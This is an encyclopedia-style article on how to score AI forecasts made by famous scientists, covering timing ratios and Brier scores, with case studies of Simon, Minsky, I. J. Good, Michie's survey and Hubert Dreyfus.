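# Celebrity scientists' forecasts about AI: how accurate they are and how they shape public expectations

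## What counts as a forecast and how to score one

Celebrity scientists' forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements by well-known researchers and technologists about what machines will do and by when. They are about as old as the field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises his forecast for the test as a 30% pass rate by 2000. Since then famous people have given dates for machines that play chess, read medical scans, drive cars and replace office workers, and some have warned that machines could end humanity. Newspapers repeat the dates to readers, most of whom cannot check the reasoning behind them.

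Many of the deadlines have now passed, but checking who was right is harder than it sounds, mostly because of how people word their forecasts.

### Who the public listens to

Much of the research on scientific fame comes from the communication scholar Declan Fahy. His *The Celebrity Scientists* (2010) examines how the mass media portrayed four British scientists, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the biologist Richard Dawkins. Coverage merged their private and public lives, the culture industries marketed their images, and their public personas came to represent truth and reason. All four drew their authority from scientific credentials, but they spoke for science in general. In *Adding celebrity to the equation*, in The Irish Times, Fahy said that people increasingly see issues "through the prism of personality". He has also urged journalists who write about Hawking to consider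 how much of his persona the media created.

Scientists used to earn their reputations almost entirely from their peers. In *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the 'Celebrity Scientist'*, Fahy traces the change to the "visible scientists" of the 1960s and 1970s, such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who used the mass media to speak directly to the public. The astronomer Carl Sagan went furthest. His 1980 television series *Cosmos* had half a billion viewers, and some colleagues held his fame against him. Critics later coined the term "Sagan Effect" for researchers' belief that the more famous a scientist is, the worse their work. The belief was false for Sagan, who had some 500 publications. Fame seems to be poor evidence that a scientist's work is either good or bad.

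Joubert, Guenther and colleagues, in *'Pandem-icons'*, treat scientists as celebrities only if they are visible and also have a place in popular culture, which few achieve. They cite earlier research showing that journalists ask visible scientists for views well beyond their own field. Their own findings partly contradict this. They picked the most visible scientist in each of 16 countries during the first year of Covid-19, and most of the 16 kept to their expertise. But these were mainly health experts talking about a disease, whereas Hawking was a physicist talking about AI.

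A celebrity scientist is a researcher or technologist whom the general public knows by name and whose views the press seeks, often on subjects outside the work that made them famous. This definition is broader than Fahy's because it includes company heads such as Elon Musk, whose authority does not rest on academic credentials.

People rely on celebrity scientists because they have little else to go on when a subject is technical. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the problem for a novice, who has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to test an expert against. Much of an expert's case also consists of "esoteric" statements, which the novice cannot verify. So he relies on indirect signs: how well the expert argues against a rival, how many other experts agree, credentials, interests, and past record. Several of these signs are unreliable. A skilled debater can seem better informed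 than she is, and agreement among experts counts only if they have some independence from each other. A second expert's belief in a claim H adds evidence only if she is more likely to share the first expert's belief when H is true than when H is false, and a disciple who always repeats his teacher's views fails that condition.

Goldman also distinguishes the objective expert, who knows more truths about a field, from the reputational expert, whom many people believe to be an objective expert. A celebrity scientist has the reputation but may not have the knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues warn of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone skilled in one domain is skilled in another. They suggest imagining the same prediction coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether it still seems as plausible.

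Track records are more promising, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence. He gives the example of a claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only experts could judge that claim, but on the day itself anyone there can check it by looking up. The same goes for a claim that a machine will do some task by 2030, as long as it is worded so that people know what to look for.

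### What a forecast claims

Suppose a famous roboticist predicts in 2010 that within ten years machines will fold laundry as well as people do, most hotels will routinely use one, and the machines will halve the number of hotel laundry jobs. The first is a capability forecast, about what machines will be able to do. The second is a deployment forecast, about how widely they will be used, and the third is a consequence forecast, about the effects of that use.

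Suppose that in 2019 a laboratory demonstrates a machine that can fold anything, but it costs more than the staff do, so hardly any hotels buy one. In 2020 travel collapses and half the laundry workers lose their jobs. The roboticist was right about capability and wrong about deployment. The job-loss figure was also right, but the machines didn't cause the losses, so a scorer who checks only the figure will give the roboticist credit for a lucky result.

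Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, made a similar distinction when they assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They counted a forecast as true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. They did not ask whether armies had adopted the technology widely, because adoption depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. They also found readiness much easier to judge objectively than adoption or impact. This suggests that forecasts of AI's capabilities will usually be easier to judge than forecasts of its deployment, and that forecasts of its consequences will be the hardest to judge.

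Armstrong and colleagues sort AI predictions by their form instead, into four types:

- **Timelines and outcome predictions** put a date on a milestone.
- **Scenarios** are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- **Plans** promise that a method will work if someone tries it, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI.
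- **Issues and metastatements** cover obstacles, proofs of impossibility and claims about the field as a whole.

Many predictions about AI don't include a date. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, searched the online literature and collected 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012. Only 95 of them gave a timeline for AI's development.

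For everything else, somebody has to extract a testable claim. Armstrong and colleagues start from the idea that a person who accepts a prediction should expect to see something different from what a person who rejects it expects. Extracting the claim means finding that difference and writing it down. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement". As it stands, the argument doesn't rule out anything a machine might do, so there is nothing to check. But the intuition behind it suggests that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI, which is a weaker claim that people can test.

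The extracted claim is often much smaller than the original. In another of their examples, Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. His result still allows a program that beats every human at everything humans will ever encounter, so in practice it rules out almost nothing, even though it sounds as if it rules out AI.

Scorers can also bias the result when they extract a testable claim from what someone said. An admirer might choose a weaker version that is likely to come true, while a critic might choose a stronger one that is likely to fail. Armstrong and colleagues ask for the most reasonable testable version, and accept that the speaker may disown it. Even careful scorers can change a claim by accident. Armstrong and colleagues first give Turing's forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000, but two pages later they list it as the claim that an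 AI will pass the test by 2000, which many readers would take as a higher bar.

### Verdicts and the timing ratio

A claim with clear content and a date can get one of six verdicts. The examples are invented, and the cut-off is December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | The event came by the deadline | In 2010: "within ten years". It comes in 2018 | 0.8 |
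| Late | The event came after the deadline | In 2010: "within ten years". It comes in 2025 | 1.5 |
| Not met | The deadline passed and the event has not come | In 2010: "within ten years". Nothing by 2026 | above 1.6 |
| Too cautious | The event came before the forecaster said it would | In 2010: "not for forty years". It comes in 2020 | 0.25 |
| Open | The deadline lies ahead | In 2020: "by 2035" | none yet |
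| Unscorable | No date, or no agreed test | "Machines will soon be wise" | none |

The timing ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. A ratio of 1 means the timing was exactly right, and 4 means the event took four times as long as predicted. For a forecast with the verdict "not met", the ratio is only a lower bound, and it grows every year. A forecast of "never" has no predicted wait and so gets no ratio, but its verdict is still "too cautious" if the event happens.

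Forecasts that something will happen "by 2035" and "in 2035" should be scored differently. A "by" forecast sets a latest date, so it is still correct if the event happens early, and the ratio only shows how much extra time the forecaster allowed. An "in" forecast is for that specific year, so it is too cautious if the event happens well before then.

"Late" and "not met" are separate categories because predicting whether something will happen takes a different skill from predicting when. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. They also found that forecasters overestimate the wait as often as they underestimate it, which supports scoring optimists and sceptics by the same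 rules.

The timing ratio has a precedent in the same study. As Kott and Perconti describe it, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event fell within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the named year, which is a timing ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. By that rule, only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline, and the forecasts they assessed had an average accuracy of 0.76. The two sets of forecasts differ in other ways, but the difference in scoring rules probably explains part of the gap.

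The ratio penalizes delays on short forecasts too heavily. A one-year delay on a one-year forecast gives a ratio of 2, while a ten-year delay on a fifty-year forecast gives 1.2. The ratio works best alongside the error in years.

### Scoring stated confidence

A probability allows a finer score. The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, someone who gave it 95% scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.16. Going from 60% to 95% therefore lowers the score by about 0.16 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.54 if it does not, so the bolder forecast scores better on average only if the real chance is above 77.5%.

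The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores, the formula used in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025). A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The paper gives reference values of 0.2 to 0.3 for humans and 0.1 to 0.2 for prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. These values are only rough guides, because scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

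The squaring also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when p = q. Exaggerating her confidence or hedging can only make her expected score worse.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the two qualities that produce a good average score over many forecasts. Calibration means that events happen about as often as predicted, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which events are more likely.

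Most public statements about AI carry no probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), who ran large forecasting tournaments, argues in *Edge Master Class 2015* that high-status pundits have learned to look as if they are taking a risk without doing so. They describe a vivid future but leave out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. He considers this rational, since the world is full of surprises and vagueness protects a reputation. In tournaments, people must attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes.

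Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether a forecaster's hit rate is good or bad. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone whose predictions come true half the time, which is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence and a bad one if they claimed 90%. One could read a flat "will" as 100% and give it a Brier score of 0 or 1, but the speaker may not have been that certain. It is fairer to judge such statements by whether they came true by their deadline, and to use the Brier score only for people who gave a probability.

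### Where scoring goes wrong

Forecasters are bad judges of their own forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues point to research on hindsight bias, the tendency to falsely remember having been right. They advise judging a forecast by its original wording and ignoring later clarifications. When they compared the inventor Ray Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions with those of volunteer assessors, they found his marks very inaccurate.

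Independent judges can still disagree in good faith when a forecast is vaguely worded. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A judge might count a chess computer, or a program that does well only on IQ tests, or neither. Kott and Perconti had ten senior army scientists rate the forecasts in their study. Eight of them rated the claim that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one called it not true at all.

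The score also depends on the scoring method. The same 81 forecasts scored 0.76 when their ratings were averaged, 81% when every forecast that was at least half true counted as correct, and 89% when a forecast counted as correct if researchers still regard the technology as a promising direction. A forecaster's publicist could quote only the highest figure without saying anything false.

Even perfect scoring can't correct for a biased selection of forecasts. Open Philanthropy observes that writers list a few old forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. Armstrong and colleagues open a chapter with a Boeing engineer's remark that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People repeat that remark because it is so wrong. Presumably plenty of engineers said sensible things about aircraft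 sizes in the same years, and nobody collected them. Studies can also miss technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. Kott and Perconti didn't count these, and they regard that as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

Suppose 100 scientists each make one forecast and 60 come true. An anthology of ten of them could have a hit rate anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on whether it collects the most embarrassing forecasts or the most prophetic. Scorers choose AI forecasts by people such as Kurzweil, Musk and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton because the forecasts are famous, and some are famous because of how they turned out. Their hit rate could therefore be higher or lower than that of scientists in general.

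## Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, 1957 to 1970

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. In part of his speech, he predicted what computers would be able to do by 1967. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, who worked at Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. They published it under both names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Both helped to found AI research. They shared the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Simon won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics.

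Simon predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or else "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

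The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the fourth prediction in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The copy on the blog Conversable Economist leaves out the last few words, stopping after "qualitative statements". Without those words, almost any theory in psychology would fit the prediction.

Simon also said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This claim is much bigger than the other four, but it can't be scored because it has no date.

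### The programs behind the predictions

Operations research, the mathematics of running factories and supply lines, dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Simon argued that most executive decisions are ill-structured, such as how to word a sick-leave policy. He thought computers could start on such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer.

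Simon's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw. It used heuristics to search for proofs and proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The extracts in Conversable Economist include his other examples. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina, which "a competent judge" had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. But he warned the audience that successful examples were still very few.

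Chess programs had also improved quickly. According to Dreyfus, a group at Los Alamos wrote a program in 1956 that could beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later, a program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. After that much progress in a year, ten years must have seemed like enough time.

Many early researchers also believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts, quotes a history of the field that attributes this belief to the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s. According to that history, somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional.

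The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced the optimisation method dynamic programming, wrote to the journal to object. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with a "Principle of Optimism" for people who want to become honoured prophets, "Never make negative predictions." It is a joke, but nobody can disprove a promise that has no date, whereas one working machine is enough to disprove a claim that machines will never do something.

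He objected more seriously to Simon's language. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote him calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell read him as calling the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They answered that they used the words exactly as people do when describing human behaviour.

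Simon's answer was at least consistent. He regarded programs that simulate thought as psychological theories, and decades later he objected when Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the comparison of mind and computer a metaphor. But Bellman seems right about the effect on an audience. The Logic Theorist found proofs in one system of logic, while people who hear that a machine "thinks" will probably assume it can do most of the other things that thinking people do.

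### How the four predictions turned out

By November 1967 none of the four had clearly come true.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Late | 4 |
| Important new theorem | 1976, 1996 or 2026, depending on the reading | Late | 1.9 to 6.9 |
| Music that critics value | No agreed test | Unscorable | none |
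| Psychological theories as programs | Most never took that form | Not met | above 6.9 |

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced their own chess program and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed. According to Dreyfus, the program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in 1997. The title was not at stake, but the match settled the question Simon had raised, 40 years after he predicted it would take 10.

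When the theorem forecast came true depends on how much of the work the machine has to do and how important the theorem has to be. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. The theorem was important, and they could not have proved it without a computer, but the computer only checked a very long list of cases in an argument that people had designed. Counting this proof gives a ratio of 1.9. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof of the Robbins conjecture by itself. The conjecture was an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, though few mathematicians would call it a major theorem. Counting from this proof instead gives a ratio of 3.9.

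The proofs of 2026 meet both conditions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. *VP ≠ VNP* (Lance Fortnow, November 2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Simon said "discover and prove" and "important", so 2026 and a ratio of 6.9 fit his words best. The Robbins proof is a reasonable choice for anyone who thinks he would have accepted a result that didn't meet both conditions.

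Simon didn't say how many critics had to accept a computer's music. If one is enough, the ILLIAC had nearly fulfilled the prediction before he made it. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but the audience was not a panel of critics, and many critics thought less of such pieces once they knew a program had composed them.

The idea that a program could be a theory of the mind spread slowly in psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies that as late as 1969 nobody there was using its computer to simulate thinking, although the center's co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists in his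 own department "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared".

Psychologists accepted the idea of thinking as computation in the late 1970s, when personal computers reached their laboratories, and many have described it that way ever since. Simon was therefore right about the direction. If the general vocabulary of information processing counts, his prediction could be called late, with a ratio a little above 2. But he said that "most theories" would be programs or statements about programs, and by that standard the prediction has still not come true.

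In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he could find the chess prediction in print. Simon gave him the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons.

Simon didn't explain why he considered his four 1957 predictions successful. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov the year before, so perhaps he meant that machines had eventually done what he predicted, and that most experts in 1957 would not have expected it. That would be a fair defence of the direction of his predictions, but each one also said "within ten years".

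### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote the line alone, as an example of the field's early hubris. Muehlhauser read the surrounding passage and found that it is about the division of labour between people and machines.

Simon's argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in a day as a person and twice as much digging. Together they get more done if the machine keeps the books and the person digs. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face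 services. He thought that by 1980 people would be "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of an organisation and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon was talking about machines with human-level intelligence. This seems too generous. Comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so people keeping some jobs would not mean that machines could not do them. Simon said outright that "technologically" they could.

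In the full passage, Simon makes a bold forecast about what machines would be able to do and a mild one about the consequences for jobs, although the line read alone suggests that nobody would have work by 1980. The capability forecast failed. No machine of 1980 came close, and machines still can't do plenty of physical work in December 2026, so the verdict is "not met" with a ratio above 3.3. The jobs forecast did much better, since people in 1980 were still driving the earth-movers and serving customers face to face.

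### Marvin Minsky and *Life* magazine

Marvin Minsky probably never made the wildest forecast of the period, though he gets the blame for it. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months after that. Other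 researchers supposedly thought this a little wishful and told Darrach "give us 15 years".

Taken at face value, the forecast expired in 1978 and was badly wrong. But Minsky immediately denied making it. According to one history of the field cited by Muehlhauser, he wrote a long rebuttal, and according to another, he "vehemently denied" making the statement. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made it up.

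The rest of the article gives good reason to believe him. Darrach misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He writes that Shakey, given the right devices and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from the earth, gathering rocks and laying planks over crevices. But according to the historian Daniel Crevier, the real Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

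The worst problem is the opening scene, in which Darrach describes following the robot as it rolls along a corridor at four miles an hour, looks into one room after another, finds a platform, and pushes a ramp into place to reach a block. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said none of this had happened. He said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

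However, the people Darrach quoted had an obvious motive to deny his account, and nobody seems to have a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Minsky later said that in those years he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's remark back only to 1977 and Minsky's use of it only to 1981, so it is weak evidence of what either man believed in 1970. Minsky may have said something rash that Darrach embellished. But because Minsky denied the quotation at the time and Darrach got so much else wrong, it should not be counted among Minsky's forecasts.

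Minsky's own publications are a better guide, and they are optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the word "may" means the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. In 1967 he went further, saying he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would lie outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "be substantially solved".

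If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and he clearly missed it. Machines now prove famous theorems, write most kinds of software and discuss almost any subject, so by 2026 a sympathetic judge could say that few compartments of intellect remain beyond them. On that view, the forecast came true but took 2 to 2.4 times as long as Minsky predicted. A stricter judge would point to everything machines still do unreliably and say the forecast has not been met. Either way he was wrong by decades, but this error is much more defensible than predicting that a machine would be able to play office politics by 1978.

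### I. J. Good and a survey of 67 researchers

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave more dates than either Simon or Minsky and stated them more carefully. Muehlhauser found four of his forecasts.

- **1959:** a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That means 1979, with a range from about 1972 to 1989.
- **1962:** a machine would start an "explosive development in science" in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.
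- **1965:** an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person, was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.
- **1970:** the ultraintelligent machine would come in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Good gave ranges and probabilities, which is more than most celebrity scientists have done since, and he revised his forecasts. But between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so it went from 20 years away to 24. His ranges were also too narrow. The last one ended in 2004, and nothing like an ultraintelligent machine had been built by then. His 1965 forecast was "more probable than not", which means a probability above 50%, so its Brier score is slightly worse than that of a 50% forecast.

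Researchers who weren't famous seem to have been more cautious. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that (figures are rounded).

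The poll dates from 1972, so the 50 years ended in 2022. The first two groups, 59% of the respondents, were too optimistic. The largest group expected the longest wait, and only its forecast could still be right.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. She suspects that some people who would have said 35 years rounded up, because there seem to have been only five options. She also counts 63 respondents, while the other accounts have 67. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives little detail about the method and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

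The survey is crude, but it is a useful check on the famous forecasts. Darrach wrote in *Life* that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers, and that all of those he asked agreed that the machine would come. Two years later, only about a quarter of the field expected it within 20 years. Opinion could have shifted a little in between as disappointments accumulated, but the survey is one more reason to distrust Darrach.

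Grace also observes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. Muehlhauser says most early AI papers did not discuss timing, and he thinks sceptics may have had less motive to write. The forecasts that people remember from the 1950s and 1960s come from a handful of authors, including Simon, Minsky and Good, and may not reflect what a typical researcher expected.

### Hubert Dreyfus's case against AI

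The best-known critic of these forecasts was Dreyfus, a philosopher whose brother Stuart worked at RAND as a computer specialist. Brey (2001) describes how RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. Dreyfus compared their field to alchemy, and they vigorously criticised his report.

Dreyfus began by reviewing AI's record in game playing, problem solving and translation. In each, he found early, dramatic success with easy tasks, followed by bold claims and then unexpected difficulty. In 1960 the creator of a program that proved theorems in school geometry wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine had done so by 1963. One reviewer praised the same program, saying it had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000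 years. Dreyfus traced that proof, which showed that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, to Pappus in about 300 AD.

Machine translation had also fallen short of expectations. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on it over ten years, and one of its pioneers now called the outlook for high-quality translation "grim". Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at amateur level, though the world championship Simon had forecast was "only two years away".

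He then tried to explain the pattern. People, he argued, have three ways of handling information that the programs of the time lacked.

The first is what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of things one isn't attending to. His example was a chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player first notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. Simon estimated that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and its defenders one by one. Dreyfus thought it more likely that a vague sense of the whole board had drawn the player's attention there. A program could only count out moves, and the number of positions to count grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead.

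People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic by ignoring minor steps, but they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. In Dreyfus's view, this sorting was the part that took insight.

The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on its context, which in turn depends on the meanings of the words in it. A person can leave all these meanings a little vague and make each as precise as the situation requires. A program that must know the exact meaning of all the other words before it can determine the meaning of one has nowhere to start.

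Dreyfus expected further progress with simple games and simple logic, little with chess or go, and none with natural language. Armstrong and colleagues call his paper "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. He was right that the optimism would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off, and he was mostly right about the reasons. Researchers did spend decades struggling with context, ambiguity and recognizing objects.

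Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from the programs he had studied to all computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that no one could work directly towards building intelligent machines until someone developed non-digital computers. He suffered an early embarrassment in 1967, when the MIT program Mac Hack beat him at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the program AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Digital computers now also translate well and converse fluently. The verdict on these points is "too cautious".

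In defence of the paper, Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was careless with terms and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running the kind of program that people wrote in the 1960s. This reading would make most of the paper defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his summary, where he says that significant progress on the hard problems must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

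Dreyfus did come close to the right answer when he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 Shannon imagined a computer that works with patterns and vague similarities, and whose single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a modern neural network. Dreyfus and Shannon both thought it would require a new kind of machine, but today's networks are programs that run on digital hardware.

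### Why an outsider did better than the founders

Judged by credentials, Dreyfus should have lost this argument. Armstrong and colleagues find nothing in his background to suggest special knowledge of AI, and they judge that readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible. The founders of AI had the best credentials available. In the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, Shannon, Minsky, McCarthy and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer wrote that ten people could make a "significant advance" on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer.

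Simon and Minsky had reason to be confident, having built careers on turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Intelligence looked like one more such problem. Understanding a sentence, which any child can do, turned out to be far harder for computers than arithmetic that only very able people could manage. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It was natural to expect the reverse, since computers could already do the arithmetic. The founders knew a great deal about what computers could do, but the forecast also depended on how hard it is to see, talk and notice things, and nobody was an expert on that. Dreyfus at least came from phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies everyday experience closely.

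Dreyfus also asked an easier question than Simon, who had to estimate how long it would take to solve problems that nobody had solved. Dreyfus compared what researchers had promised with what they had delivered, found a gap in every area, and expected the gap to continue. This took patient reading but very little computer science, and he had no program of his own to defend. Newell knew the difficulties well and discussed them in 1962 with what Dreyfus calls "a candor rare in the field", but Simon was still making enthusiastic claims.

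A reader commenting on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus chapter, objected that Dreyfus was a professional naysayer, and that someone who always answers "never" will be right for a while about anything difficult, as a stopped clock is right twice a day. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also got the reasons right, which a stopped clock can't do. Dreyfus's analysis of 1960s chess programs deserves credit, but he offered no way to tell which problems would take 10 years and which would take 50, which is what people usually want from a forecast.

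Many insiders thought Dreyfus's analysis was worthless too. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which he said was meant to show that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional". He saw "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Later events supported Papert more than Dreyfus on that point, because Deep Blue won largely by counting out moves, as checkers programs had done, with vastly more computing power.

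Dreyfus's example doesn't show that outsiders are usually right. The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked AI in a 1961 book, and Muehlhauser found its first four chapters so unpersuasive that he stopped reading. Taube's main argument was that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence, but he never explained why it doesn't also rule out human intelligence. Few people remember Taube, so Dreyfus has come to stand for outside critics as a group.

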